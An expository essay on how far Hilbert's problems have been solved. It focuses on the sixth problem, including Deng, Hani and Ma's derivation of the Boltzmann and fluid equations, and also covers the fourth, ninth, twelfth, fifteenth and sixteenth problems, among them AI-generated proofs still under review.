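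The uniqueness fails for a field, which has a value at every point of space and so involves infinitely many quantities. Quantum field theory therefore needed its own axioms. Arthur Wightman formulated some in the early 1950s and published them with Lars Gårding in 1964. He requires the fields to respect the symmetries of special relativity, and the theory to have a single vacuum state and no states of lower energy. Fields at two points in space and time that no light signal can connect must also not affect each other. In the same year Rudolf Haag and Daniel Kastler proposed axioms that start instead from the collection of quantities measurable in each region of space and time, and impose similar conditions on these collections.

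Nobody has constructed an interacting field that satisfies either set of axioms in the four dimensions of actual space and time. Particles that never interact satisfy both sets, and from the late 1960s James Glimm, Arthur Jaffe and others constructed interacting fields that do so in fewer dimensions. Kolmogorov's axioms never had this difficulty, because the probabilities for a single die satisfy them.

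In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made closing the gap for Yang–Mills theories one of its prize problems. Physicists use these field theories to describe the forces inside the atomic nucleus, among other things. The problem is to prove that a quantum version exists in four dimensions for every compact simple symmetry group, under axioms at least as strong as Wightman's. The proof must also establish a *mass gap*, a number Δ > 0 such that no state has an energy between that of the vacuum and Δ. This means that even the theory's lightest particle has a positive mass.

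This is nearly a precise problem, although "at least as strong" leaves the solver some choice of axioms. It was formulated 100 years after Hilbert's list and has had no accepted solution in the 26 years since. But these intervals are little evidence about Hilbert's own question, because he could not have asked about quantum fields in 1900. Counting von Neumann's book as an answer after 32 years calls for the same caution.

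### From colliding spheres to Boltzmann's equation

The passage from atoms to fluids is different, because Hilbert asked for it in 1900. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, divide it into two steps. Mathematicians first derive the Boltzmann equation from Newton's laws for particles, then derive the fluid equations from it.

The model gas consists of N identical hard spheres of diameter ε in a box without walls, where a sphere that leaves on the right re-enters on the left. The spheres move in straight lines until two of them touch. If ω is the unit vector along the line between their centres, the velocities v and v₁ change to

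v′ = v − ((v − v₁)·ω)ω

v₁′ = v₁ + ((v − v₁)·ω)ω

The spheres swap the parts of their velocities that lie along ω and keep the rest, so total momentum and energy stay the same. If a sphere moving at speed 1 hits a resting one with ω at 45 degrees to the moving sphere's path, both spheres leave at speed 1/√2, at right angles to each other.

In 1872 Boltzmann proposed a way to describe a gas without following each particle. He used a function f(t, x, v), the density at time t of particles with position x and velocity v. For hard spheres it should satisfy

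∂f/∂t + v·∇f = ∫∫ (f′f₁′ − f f₁) ((v − v₁)·ω)₊ dω dv₁

The left side describes free motion. On the right, f′f₁′ counts the collisions that give a sphere velocity v, and f f₁ counts those in which a sphere loses that velocity. The last factor is the speed at which the two spheres approach each other.

Multiplying f by f₁ gives the density of pairs only if the two spheres are independent before they meet. This can hold at the start, but each collision makes the two spheres involved dependent on each other. A derivation has to prove that this dependence stays negligible, as Boltzmann assumed.

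Just stating exactly what to prove took decades. Deng and colleagues credit Harold Grad with making the question concrete, in work that *Derivation of the Boltzmann Equation from Hard-Sphere Dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) dates to 1958. Grad specified how the number of spheres, N, and their size must change together. In three dimensions, a moving sphere hits any other whose centre lies within a distance ε of its path. Over a distance L it sweeps out a tube of volume πε²L, so in a box of volume 1 it meets about πNε²L others. To keep the collision rate steady as ε shrinks, Nε² must therefore stay fixed. This is called the *Boltzmann–Grad limit*.

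The gas becomes thinner in this limit. With Nε² = 1 and ε = 0.001, there are a million spheres, and they fill about 0.05 per cent of the box. With ε = 0.000001, there are a trillion, and they fill a thousandth of that fraction. The limit is a reasonable match for air, whose molecules take up roughly a thousandth of the space, but not for water, whose molecules take up more than a third.

### Why Lanford's theorem covers so little time

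Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that the density of the spheres converges to the solution of Boltzmann's equation in this limit, if the spheres start out nearly independent. His theorem holds only for a small fraction of the average time between a sphere's collisions. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second, so the theorem covers less than a billionth of a second.

The restriction comes from Lanford's method. The chance that a given sphere collides depends on where a second sphere is, so the equation for one sphere contains the joint density of two, the equation for two contains the joint density of three, and so on. Lanford substituted each equation into the one before, which gives the density at time t as an infinite sum over possible histories with no collision, one collision, two collisions and so on. He then proved that histories in which two spheres collide after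 an earlier encounter, either direct or through other spheres, become negligible as ε shrinks. The remaining histories give the same sum as Boltzmann's equation.

His bound on the histories with n collisions has roughly the form (Ct)ⁿ, where C depends on the initial density. The terms add up to a finite total only if t is less than 1/C. A simple equation gives an idea of the problem:

y′ = −y², y(0) = 1

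Its solution, y = 1/(1 + t), exists for all later times, but repeated substitution gives the series 1 − t + t² − t³ + …, which converges only for t below 1. Lanford's estimates also ignore the cancellation between collisions that add to f and collisions that subtract from it. Bodineau and colleagues compare such estimates, with some exaggeration, to solving y′ = y², whose solution does become infinite.

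Although Lanford's theorem holds only for a short time, it settled an old dispute. Josef Loschmidt had objected in 1876 that Newton's laws work equally well backwards, while Boltzmann's equation has a direction in time because entropy increases. Lanford showed that the two are compatible. Reversing every velocity would send the gas back to its starting state, but the reversed spheres are no longer independent in the way the theorem requires, because their positions and velocities contain exactly the correlations that make them retrace their paths.

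The theorem cannot be extended by applying it again at the end of each short interval, because it requires an initial bound that holds at every position and velocity but controls correlations at the end only on average. Bodineau and colleagues regard this loss as part of the passage to irreversible behaviour, so no one could simply remove it.

Later authors refined the result but got past the time limit only in special settings, such as a gas close to equilibrium. *From Newton to Boltzmann* (2012), by Isabelle Gallagher, Laure Saint-Raymond and Benjamin Texier, also treats particles with short-range forces, but its proof still holds only for a fraction of the average time to a first collision.

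### How Deng, Hani and Ma extended the time

In *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024), Deng, Hani and Ma proved that, for spheres in unbounded space, the convergence lasts for any finite period over which Boltzmann's equation has a sufficiently smooth solution.

They divide the period into layers, each much shorter than the average time between collisions. At the end of every layer, they split the joint density of the spheres into a part in which the spheres are independent and a remainder that contains the correlations. They compare the independent part directly with the solution of Boltzmann's equation and trace only the remainder back through earlier layers. Lanford's method expanded everything, including the part that the equation already describes.

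The remainder still involves a huge number of possible histories. Deng and colleagues draw each one as a graph, with a point for each encounter and lines for the paths between them. Spheres that meet again after an earlier connection create a cycle. If a graph has m points and ρ independent cycles, the number of such graphs is at most about

Cᵐ mᵖ, with p = ρ

and the authors set aside graphs in which m exceeds a power of |log ε|. The hard part is to show that each graph is unlikely enough to compensate for their number. Simplifying slightly, Bodineau and colleagues give the bound for one graph as

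τ^(m/9) × ε^(γρ)

where τ is the length of a layer and γ is a positive constant. If τ is small, its power outweighs Cᵐ. The power of ε outweighs the other factor, because each additional cycle multiplies the number of graphs by at most a power of |log ε| and divides the probability by a power of 1/ε. When ε falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, |log ε| only doubles, while 1/ε grows a thousandfold.

The proof was difficult because it needed a small factor for *every* cycle. A cycle is unlikely because a sphere has to be aimed precisely to hit a tiny target again. But when cycles overlap, one lucky aim may produce several at once, so they do not each contribute a separate small factor. The proof uses algorithms to cut a complicated graph into pieces with one or two encounters and calculate the probabilities piece by piece. The order of the cuts affects how many small factors result. For a ladder-shaped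 graph across two layers, starting at one end gives a small factor for each rung, while a badly chosen order may give only one for the whole ladder.

A few spheres that keep colliding within one layer need separate treatment, because their first recollision can determine all the rest. The 2024 proof uses a 1998 theorem by Dmitri Burago, Serge Ferleger and Alexey Kononenko, which limits how often a fixed number of spheres in unbounded space can collide. If more collisions occur than the theorem allows, another sphere must be involved, and its unknown path provides a further small factor.

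The limit does not hold in a box without walls, where spheres that fly apart can come round and meet again. The 2025 paper replaces it with new cutting rules and estimates. For example, two spheres can collide twice in a row only if their relative velocity points almost exactly along a direction that leads round the box and back to the start, which is unlikely.

Deng and Hani originally developed the cutting method to study large systems of interacting waves, not gases. Deng had the underlying idea in 2021, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago Prof. Yu Deng receives Fields Medal, highest honor in mathematics*. Someone who tried in 2015 to forecast the answer by following the literature on hard spheres would have missed the work that mattered most.

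### From Boltzmann's equation to fluids

Fluid equations describe a gas by its density ρ, average velocity u and temperature T at each point. Collisions preserve mass, momentum and energy, so averaging Boltzmann's equation over all velocities gives a balance law for each of these quantities. These laws also contain pressures and heat flows, which ρ, u and T do not determine in general.

They do determine them if collisions are very frequent. The velocities at each place then approach a bell-shaped distribution,

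ρ / (2πT)^(3/2) × e^(−|v − u|²/2T)

in three dimensions. The pressure of this distribution is ρT, and inserting it into the balance laws gives the compressible Euler equations, which describe a gas without friction. Hilbert explained the rough idea himself in 1912. Several mathematicians later made it rigorous for smooth flows, so this step was already in place when Deng and colleagues needed it.

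Lanford's theorem covers too short a time to derive the fluid equations. When collisions are frequent, each sphere collides many times while the fluid moves noticeably, but the theorem stops applying before most spheres have collided once. Deng and colleagues' result holds for longer, and they combined it with existing results to derive the compressible Euler equations. For small disturbances of a gas in equilibrium, followed over longer times, they also derived the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which include friction and heat conduction.

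They assume hard spheres in a two- or three-dimensional box without walls, random and nearly independent starting positions, and a smooth solution of the fluid equations throughout the period. The simplest version takes the limits in order, first letting ε go to zero at a fixed collision rate α and then letting α grow. One may also take both together, but then α multiplied by the elapsed time must remain much smaller than

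√(log |log ε|)

This expression grows very slowly, from about 1.8 when the diameter is 10⁻¹⁰ of the width of the box to only 2.3 when it is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem therefore gives the correct equations in the limit, but no useful estimate of their accuracy for a gas with molecules of a given size.

### Peer review and recognition

The *Annals of Mathematics* has accepted the 2024 paper, which contains most of the difficult argument. The 2025 paper, which adds the box and the fluid equations, is less well established. Bodineau and colleagues still called it a preprint in early 2026, and there was no public sign by December that a journal had accepted it.

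Specialists have nevertheless examined the method closely. Bodineau and his co-authors, who had spent years on the time restriction, explained the 2024 proof in detail for the Bourbaki seminar, a long-running series in Paris where mathematicians present other people's results. In July 2026 Deng received a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. The International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) lists his derivation of Boltzmann's equation "for rarefied gases" among the reasons, and its citation does not mention Hilbert.

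Other descriptions of the same work differ in how much they claim. The Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World's Top Mathematicians* (2026) calls it "a leap forward" in a centuries-long quest. Frank Calegari, who chairs Deng's department at Chicago, said that it resolves a fundamental problem going back to Hilbert. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Yu Deng*, the citation for a research award to Deng and Hani, says that they and Ma "have solved part of the problem" of deriving large-scale laws from microscopic models, but that the problem remains "essentially unsolved".

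### Has anyone solved the sixth problem?

Deng and colleagues announce a solution to the sixth problem only "as it pertains to the program of deriving the fluid equations from Newton's laws" through Boltzmann's theory, and acknowledge that a broad reading of the problem could include all of modern mathematical physics. They were less careful in the 2024 paper, where they promised that the sequel would give "a full resolution to Hilbert's sixth problem".

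Even the limited claim depends on their reading of Hilbert. In the sentence about limiting processes, he cites Boltzmann's book on the principles of mechanics but never mentions Boltzmann's equation. He refers to the kinetic theory of gases only in the passage on probability. Going through Boltzmann's equation is a sensible way to carry out the task, but Hilbert did not prescribe it. As with the thirteenth problem, mathematicians may have solved a substitute for the problem Hilbert posed.

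The derivation's route restricts the result to dilute gases. *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) explains that the derivation first obtains Boltzmann's equation and then rescales it to get the fluid equations. By the time collisions become frequent, the spheres already fill a vanishing share of the box. The pressure in the resulting Euler equations is ρT, the pressure of an ideal gas. Water behaves differently because its molecules are crowded together and attract one another. Hilbert wrote about continua, which include liquids and elastic solids as well as gases.

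Bodineau and colleagues consider the direct passage from particles to real fluids, without thinning the gas, "far from being understood". Mathematicians have a full result only for models that add random disturbances to the particles' motion. Real molecules also attract each other weakly at any distance, unlike hard spheres, which affect each other only on contact. For forces of unlimited range, even the dilute limit remains open.

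Another doubt concerns the smoothness assumption. Solutions of the Euler equations stop being smooth at shock waves, which form in compressible gases, for example in front of a supersonic aircraft. Alexander Gorban's *Hilbert's Sixth Problem: The Endless Road to Rigour* (2018) cites two earlier papers on this step, by Marshall Slemrod (2013) and by Gorban and Ilya Karlin (2014). Gorban and Karlin had found, in simplified models, that the exact fluid equations derived from a kinetic equation contain terms that the usual fluid equations lack. Slemrod argued that such terms might not vanish near a shock, in which case the Euler equations would be the wrong limit there. The 2025 theorem does not refute him, because it applies only while the flow is smooth.

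Hilbert also asked for more than a theory of fluids, and deriving one theory from another is only part of axiomatizing physics. Deng and colleagues take Newton's laws as axioms, but physicists now regard those laws as an approximation to quantum mechanics and relativity. Physicists also have no accepted theory that combines quantum fields with gravity. A complete set of axioms for physics would require such a theory, and later discoveries could make the axioms incomplete again.

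The objection that Newton's laws are only approximate does not count against the derivation, since Hilbert asked how the motion of continua follows from the atomic view of 1900. The restriction to dilute gases is a more serious objection, because it leaves out most of the materials to which his question applies. If the 2025 paper holds up, Deng and colleagues have solved the problem that Grad made precise in 1958 and connected it to the equations of fluids, but this is only part of the sixth problem.

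### One problem, several dates

The table lists the parts by when mathematicians made them exact and when they answered them, with a plus sign for those still open.

| Part | Exact version | Answer | Years from 1900 to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms for probability | 1933 | 1933 | 33 |
| Axioms for quantum mechanics (not yet a subject in 1900) | 1932 | 1932 | 32 |
| Yang–Mills theory with a mass gap (not yet a subject in 1900) | 2000 | Open | 126+ |
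| Boltzmann's equation from hard spheres, for a very short time | 1958 | 1975 | 75 |
| Boltzmann's equation from hard spheres, while a smooth solution lasts | 1958 | 2024 | 124 |
| Fluid equations for a dilute gas | 1958 | 2025, not yet reviewed | 125 |
| Fluid equations for liquids and dense gases | None agreed | Open | 126+ |
| Axioms for all of physics | None | Open | 126+ |

For the two axiomatization tasks that have answers, the exact version and the answer have the same date, because stating the axioms properly is the solution. Splitting the wait into time to definition and time to answer therefore adds nothing for these tasks. The split is informative for the gas problem, where Grad's formulation took 58 years and the proof of the long-time result took another 66.

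In the full table of Hilbert's problems, the part of the sixth problem that covers physics other than probability has no resolution date under either rule. The strict rule clearly doesn't allow one. Under the lenient rule, a grader could enter 2025 by treating the dilute gas as the main case, but that is hard to defend while the paper awaits review and the Clay Mathematics Institute describes even the broader problem of deriving large-scale laws as essentially unsolved.

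This judgment has a large effect on the statistics. If the sixth problem had a lenient date of 2025, 6 of the 11 programmes would count as answered instead of 5, and the median wait across the 11 would be 125 years, which is the sixth problem's own wait. The p-value for the lenient comparison with precise problems would rise from 0.07 to 0.15.

Splitting off probability matters just as much, because if the sixth problem counts as a single entry, none of the programmes has a strict answer. Two people who predicted in 1900 that the sixth problem would be solved within 40 years and that it would still be open in 2026 could also both claim to have been right, the first about probability and the second about physics.

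## Broad problems that became fields of research

Several of Hilbert's programmes never became a single question that everybody accepts, but mathematicians worked on them, and some of that work grew into large fields. Mathematicians make *progress* on a programme when they can prove something relevant that they could not prove before. A programme reaches *closure* when specialists agree that nothing Hilbert asked for is left to do. Under the strict rule, only closure counts, so ten of the eleven programmes are listed as open although mathematicians made progress on all of them.

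### Straight lines as shortest paths

Hilbert's fourth problem is to find the geometries in which a straight line is the shortest path between two points, and to study each one. Papadopoulos (2013), in *On Hilbert's fourth problem*, explains that Hilbert was thinking of systems of axioms that replace Euclid's axioms about congruent angles with the assumption that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Mathematicians now usually phrase the problem in terms of distance functions, which Maurice Fréchet defined in general only some years after 1900. Papadopoulos lists at least five settings for the problem, and the answer depends on the setting.

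On smooth surfaces of the kind Gauss studied, Eugenio Beltrami had settled the matter in 1865, 35 years before Hilbert asked. Only surfaces of constant curvature, such as the plane and the sphere, can be mapped to a flat plane so that shortest paths become straight lines. With more general distances there are vastly more examples. Herbert Busemann, who worked on the problem for about 50 years, gave this one, where x is the horizontal coordinate:

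d(p, q) = |p − q| + |e^x(p) − e^x(q)|

Along a straight line, x never reverses direction, so the extra terms for successive stretches add up exactly, and no detour can reduce their total. Straight lines therefore remain the shortest paths, even though the distance from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is 2.7 and the distance from (1, 0) to (2, 0) is 5.7. Any other increasing function could replace the exponential.

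In 1903 Hilbert's student Georg Hamel described all sufficiently smooth distances in two and three dimensions for which straight lines are shortest paths, and his contemporaries accepted this as a solution to Hilbert's fourth problem under those assumptions. Busemann found Hamel's formula unilluminating and proposed a clearer construction. It assigns a weight to every set of lines in the plane and defines the distance from p to q as the total weight of the lines that cross the segment between them. A line that enters a triangle through one side must leave through another, so no side can be longer than the other two together. If q lies on the segment from p to r, each line that crosses the segment crosses only one of its two pieces, so the distances add up. Spreading the weight evenly gives ordinary distance.

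In 1973 Aleksei Pogorelov proved that, in the plane, every continuous distance of the required kind that is the same in both directions comes from such a weighting. *Geometry in the twentieth century* (2024) quotes him acknowledging that the idea came from a report Busemann gave in Moscow in 1966.

People who call the fourth problem solved usually mean this theorem and its extensions to more dimensions. They have a good case for the first half of what Hilbert wanted, which was to describe all the geometries. The second half, studying each of them, is hopeless because there are too many. Busemann concluded that Hilbert had not known this, called that half "not at all well posed", and reported that mathematicians no longer counted it as part of the problem. Anyone who dates the solution to 1973 is therefore leaving out the second half. Papadopoulos notes that mathematicians had also considered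 the problem solved at several earlier times, each time under a different interpretation.

### Reciprocity laws

The ninth problem grew out of a pattern in remainders. The equation x² = 5 has a solution "modulo p", where p is a prime, if the square of some whole number x leaves the same remainder as 5 when divided by p. It has a solution modulo 11, because 4² = 16 leaves remainder 5, but none modulo 7. Apart from 2 and 5, the primes that allow a solution are exactly those ending in 1 or 9. Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity gives a rule like this for every equation x² = a.

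In the title of the problem, Hilbert asks for the most general reciprocity law in any number field, meaning the fractions enlarged by the roots of some polynomial. In the text below it, he mentions only higher powers in place of squares. Artin's law of 1927 covers these and applies to every polynomial whose symmetries commute, where a symmetry is a permutation of the roots that preserves all algebraic relations among them. For such a polynomial, the number of solutions modulo a prime depends only on which of finitely many classes the prime belongs to, as with the last digit above. The problem can therefore be called solved only if we go by Hilbert's text rather than his title.

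The polynomial x³ − 2 shows what Artin's law leaves out. It has six symmetries, and the order in which one applies them matters. Modulo 7 it has no roots, but modulo 31 it has three (4, 7 and 20), although 7 and 31 leave the same remainder on division by 24. No other modulus gives a rule either. The pattern appears instead in an infinite product:

q(1 − q⁶)(1 − q¹²)(1 − q¹⁸)… × (1 − q¹⁸)(1 − q³⁶)(1 − q⁵⁴)…

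= q − q⁷ − q¹³ − q¹⁹ + q²⁵ + 2q³¹ − q³⁷ + 2q⁴³ + …

For each prime p, the number of roots is one more than the coefficient of qᵖ. This gives no roots for 7, three for 31, and one for 5, since q⁵ does not appear in the product and so has coefficient 0. The product is a *modular form*, a function with unusually many symmetries of its own.

In a 1967 letter to André Weil, Robert Langlands proposed that functions of this general type govern all polynomial equations over number fields. Number theorists now treat his conjectures, the *Langlands programme*, as the modern version of the ninth problem. They have proved important cases, including the one Andrew Wiles needed for Fermat's last theorem, but the general statement remains largely unproved.

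AI systems produced work on the Langlands programme in 2026 but did not settle it. *What the Machine Invented* describes an OpenAI manuscript on one case of the programme, which relies on another preprint from August of that year. A further OpenAI preprint claims progress on the quantum geometric Langlands programme, which is related to the original but does not deal with number fields. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a checking tool called OSVerify found at least one mistake in each of eleven preprints, including this one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after correction.

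### Formulas for abelian fields

The twelfth problem starts from the same commuting symmetries but asks for formulas. An *abelian* field is one whose symmetries commute. Leopold Kronecker's theorem covers abelian fields built over the fractions. All their numbers come from values of a single function, e^(2πix), at fractions x. For example, if ζ = e^(2πi/5), then

√5 = ζ − ζ² − ζ³ + ζ⁴

Hilbert's twelfth problem asked for functions whose values generate the abelian extensions of any number field. Class field theory, which includes Artin's reciprocity law, solved the abelian part of the ninth problem. It classifies the abelian extensions of a given number field but does not in general supply the numbers that generate them, so the twelfth problem remained open.

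By 1920 mathematicians had such functions for the fields obtained by adding the square root of a negative whole number. In 2021 Samit Dasgupta and Mahesh Kakde proved a different kind of formula for *totally real* fields, where every root of the defining polynomial is real, as with x² − 2. The formula computes certain numbers called Brumer–Stark units. They also proved that these units, together with some easily found square roots, generate all abelian fields over a totally real field.

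Their formula uses integration over p-adic numbers, where closeness depends on divisibility by powers of a prime. Hilbert asked for functions of complex variables, so a strict reader could reject the answer even for totally real fields. Even on a looser reading the answer is incomplete, because most number fields are not totally real. The field generated by the cube root of 2, for example, is not, because only one of the three roots of x³ − 2 is real. Conjectures that Harold Stark made in the 1970s would also supply generators over some of these other fields.

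### Schubert's counting methods

In the 1870s, Hermann Schubert counted geometric figures by a method that worked well but that nobody could justify. To find how many lines meet four given lines in space, he moved the four so that the first two meet and the last two meet. A line that meets both lines of the first pair then either passes through their common point or lies in their common plane, and the same holds for the second pair. Only two lines qualify, the one joining the two points and the one where the two planes intersect. Schubert assumed that the move did not change the number of lines, so he concluded that the general answer is also two.

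Such counts can be wrong. Jakob Steiner claimed that 7,776 conics (curves such as ellipses) touch five given conics. The correct number is 3,264. Steiner's calculation also included straight lines counted twice, which formally touch every conic. In the fifteenth problem, Hilbert therefore asked for a proof of Schubert's numbers and for the exact limits within which the method is valid.

Bartel van der Waerden supplied a topological foundation in 1930. He replaced each condition by an algebraic object that stays the same when the given figures move. Let s stand for "meets a given line", a for "passes through a given point" and b for "lies in a given plane". Multiplying two symbols means imposing both conditions. Schubert's argument becomes

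s² = a + b, so s⁴ = a² + 2ab + b² = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2

Exactly one line passes through two given points, and exactly one lies in two given planes. In general, no line both passes through a given point and lies in a given plane. Weil later gave the theory an algebraic foundation that also works over other number systems.

*Schubert Calculus according to Schubert* judges that this work has "largely accomplished" the task and confirmed most of Schubert's numbers. One of the largest, the count of 5,819,539,783,680 twisted cubics (a type of curve) that touch twelve given quadric surfaces, was not confirmed until 1987. A foundation does not necessarily provide a practical way to calculate, however, and Duan and Zhao (2021), in *Schubert calculus and Intersection theory of Flag manifolds*, treat the missing calculation rule as a central part of the problem. They work with flag manifolds, spaces whose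 points are nested figures such as a point on a line in a plane. They claim to have found a general rule and so to have solved the fifteenth problem "satisfactorily".

*Introduction to the Cohomology of the Flag Variety* (2025) also describes a rigorous algorithm and says one could now call the problem completely solved, but concedes that this is still debatable because Hilbert's request is less specific than the Riemann hypothesis. The fifteenth problem is probably the closest of the remaining programmes to being resolved. Specialists still disagree about how much Hilbert asked for. For example, a flag manifold is not the natural space for counting conics or twisted cubics, so a rule for flag manifolds does not by itself cover everything Schubert counted.

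### Ovals of algebraic curves

One half of the sixteenth problem concerns the closed loops, or ovals, of a curve defined by a polynomial equation in two variables. Axel Harnack had proved in 1876 that a smooth curve of degree d has at most (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 + 1 separate pieces, or 11 for degree 6. Hilbert asked how the pieces can lie relative to one another.

Hilbert believed that 11 ovals can be arranged in only two ways, with one oval surrounding either one or nine of the others and the rest lying outside it. Around 1970, Dmitri Gudkov found a third arrangement, with five inside and five outside, and showed that there are no more. His work led Vladimir Arnold and Vladimir Rokhlin to connect the ovals with the topology of four-dimensional spaces. *The XVI-th Hilbert problem about limit cycles* reports a classification for all degrees below 8, but the classification for degree 8 is still incomplete.

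The Weizmann Institute nevertheless describes the question about ovals as answered, and counts all but two of Hilbert's 23 problems as solved. Calling the ovals question answered is defensible only if the general theory counts as the answer. Hilbert's readers could reasonably have expected a list of arrangements for each degree, which mathematicians do not have.

### Dulac's proof and its repairs

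The other half concerns differential equations x′ = P(x, y), y′ = Q(x, y), where P and Q are polynomials and a solution is a path in the plane. A *limit cycle* is a closed path with no other closed path right next to it. The system

x′ = x − y − x(x² + y²), y′ = x + y − y(x² + y²)

has one, the circle of radius 1. Paths that start inside it spiral outwards towards the circle, except for the point at rest in the centre, and those that start outside spiral inwards.

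Hilbert asked for the maximum number and the positions of the limit cycles that a polynomial system of degree d can have. The maximum is now written H(d). Linear systems have no limit cycles, so H(1) = 0, which is the only known value according to *Weakly Normally Hyperbolic Invariant Tori* (2026). Mathematicians have found systems of degree 2 with four limit cycles.

In 1923 Henri Dulac tried to prove a weaker claim, that no single system has infinitely many limit cycles. If one did, the cycles would have to pile up against a rest point, a closed path, or a loop made of several rest points and the paths connecting them. Dulac studied the *return map* near such a loop. A path that starts at distance x from the loop comes back after one circuit at distance f(x), so each cycle corresponds to a solution of f(x) = x. He worked out an expansion that approximates f better and better for small x.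 If the expansion differs from x, the first differing term dominates close to the loop and prevents cycles from piling up there. Dulac concluded that if the expansion is exactly x, then f(x) = x everywhere nearby, so all paths there are closed and none is a limit cycle.

The last inference is wrong in general. Consider

f(x) = x + e^(−1/x) sin(1/x)

The extra term shrinks faster than any power of x, so it does not appear in an expansion in powers of x. At x = 0.05 it is already around a billionth. But it equals zero infinitely many times as x approaches 0, which would produce infinitely many cycles. Closing the gap requires proving that return maps of polynomial systems never contain such a term.

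Dulac's proof stood for almost sixty years before a gap was found. *Limit cycles of planar vector fields* (2018) dates the discovery to lectures Yulij Ilyashenko gave in 1981, while *Hilbert's 16th problem. I. When differential systems meet variational methods* (2019) gives 1985. In the meantime, Ivan Petrovskii and Evgenii Landis had published a solution of the whole second half of the problem, including a maximum of three cycles for degree 2. Others found a gap in it by 1959, and the later examples with four cycles disproved the maximum of three. Ilyashenko wrote that after eighty years, knowledge of the problem "was almost the same as at the time when the problem was stated".

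Jean Écalle and Ilyashenko independently published long repairs of Dulac's proof in 1991 and 1992, and for three decades mathematicians regarded the finiteness theorem as settled. In 2021, Ilyashenko announced at a conference that his own version had a flaw. Yeung's *On the monograph "Finiteness Theorems for limit cycles"* (2024) identified another and gave a counterexample to a claim on which the proof depends. Ilyashenko's expansions are fine enough to detect hidden terms, but his argument does not rule out that the expansions themselves oscillate. In *A note on Hilbert 16th Problem* (2024), Armengol Gasull and Paulo Santana wrote more cautiously of a "possible gap" and made sure that their own results did not depend on the theorem.

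Nobody has found an error in Écalle's proof, but according to Yeung, specialists have not digested it, and nobody has yet written an accessible and detailed version. Ilyashenko's earlier theorem, for loops whose rest points are all of the simplest saddle type, is not in dispute. Yeung also thinks the existence of two published proofs did harm, because partial results received less attention than they deserved. The mistaken belief that the problem was settled slowed progress, as it did on the twenty-first problem before Bolibrukh overturned the accepted answer.

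### The missing bound

Proving that each system has finitely many cycles would not prove that H(d) is finite, because one system of degree 2 might have ten cycles, another a thousand, and so on without limit. *Around Hilbert-Arnold Problem* points out that neither repair of Dulac's proof extends to this question. It discusses an exact statement that would imply a bound, the Global Finiteness Conjecture, which concerns whole families of equations whose coefficients vary within a limited range. Stephen Smale asked a stronger question, stated in *Limit-Cycle Replication via Chebyshev Pullbacks and a Quadratic Ceiling for Separable Schemes* (2026) as whether H(d) is at most d^q for some fixed number q.

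In 1994, Freddy Dumortier, Robert Roussarie and Christiane Rousseau identified 121 types of loop for degree 2 and showed that H(2) is finite if each type can produce only a limited number of cycles when the coefficients change slightly. *Quantitative theory of ordinary differential equations and tangential Hilbert 16th problem* still describes an explicit bound for general degree as very remote.

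Many solutions have been claimed. The 2019 paper on variational methods offers an explicit bound that would also settle Smale's version, but other specialists have not treated the question as closed. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 160-page manuscript claiming that H(d) is finite for every d. According to *What the Machine Invented*, the manuscript's method bypasses the repairs of Dulac's proof. The survey singles out 80 pages of technical checks as needing detailed examination. No proof-checking program has confirmed the main theorem, and OpenAI formalized only a companion result about a special family of equations.

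OpenAI's release as a whole gives some reason to wait. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days after the release that 42 per cent of the problems had a complete Lean proof, and that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. *Hierarchical Melnikov Realization* (2026), which constructs systems with more limit cycles than earlier ones of the same degree, still calls the finiteness of H(d) a central question. The entry therefore remains open. Even if the proof is accepted, Hilbert's request will be unfinished, because the manuscript shows only that a bound exists and gives no way to calculate it, even for degree 2.

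### Quadratic forms, variational problems and simple proofs

The eleventh problem, on quadratic equations over number fields, has a nearly complete theory. Hasse showed that such an equation has a solution in the field exactly when it has one in the real (or complex) numbers and in every p-adic version of the field. The test fails for whole numbers. The equation x² + 11y² = 3 has no whole-number solution, even though it has the solution x = y = 1/2 and has whole-number solutions modulo every number.

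Hilbert's twentieth problem concerns the existence of solutions to variational problems. Hilbert allowed rougher solutions, and mathematicians accepted them, as they did in the nineteenth problem. They also found that some restrictions are unavoidable. For example, if a region has dents, a smooth soap film that forms the graph of a function over it may not exist for every boundary curve.

The twenty-second problem is to express the variables in a relation as single-valued functions of a parameter, such as x = cos t and y = sin t for x² + y² = 1. Henri Poincaré and Paul Koebe settled the case of two complex variables in 1907. Hilbert also mentioned relations among three or more variables, for which no comparable general theorem exists.

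The calculus of variations, the subject of Hilbert's twenty-third problem, gained new branches. In the 1950s Pontryagin and Richard Bellman developed methods for steering a system so as to minimize some quantity, such as the fuel a rocket uses.

Hilbert drafted a twenty-fourth problem but left it off the list, and the historian Rüdiger Thiele found it in Hilbert's notebooks in Göttingen. The problem was to find criteria for the simplicity of proofs and to prove that a given proof is the simplest possible. Length is an imperfect measure of simplicity because it depends on the chosen axioms and because the shortest proof may be hard to understand. Gödel showed in 1936 that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. Hilbert never explained why he dropped the problem. It would have been the vaguest on the list, since there isn't even an agreed subject to develop.

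### Failed problems or successful fields

One can regard these outcomes as failures, since Hilbert wanted problems to be settled exactly and these were not. After more than a century, the Weizmann Institute still classifies several of them differently from the commonly repeated tally, a disagreement that is hard to imagine for the third or seventh problem. People who announce a solution, as with the fourth, have often dropped the part of the problem that could not be solved.

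The people who worked on the problems tend to see them as successes. Ilyashenko (2002), in *Centennial History of Hilbert's 16th Problem*, admits that the second half is unsolved even for degree 2 and that several attempts failed. But he credits the problem with inspiring advances in bifurcation theory (how solutions change when coefficients do), foliations and parts of algebraic geometry. The 2025 introduction to flag varieties lists even more areas in which Schubert's methods inspired advances, from cohomology to combinatorics.

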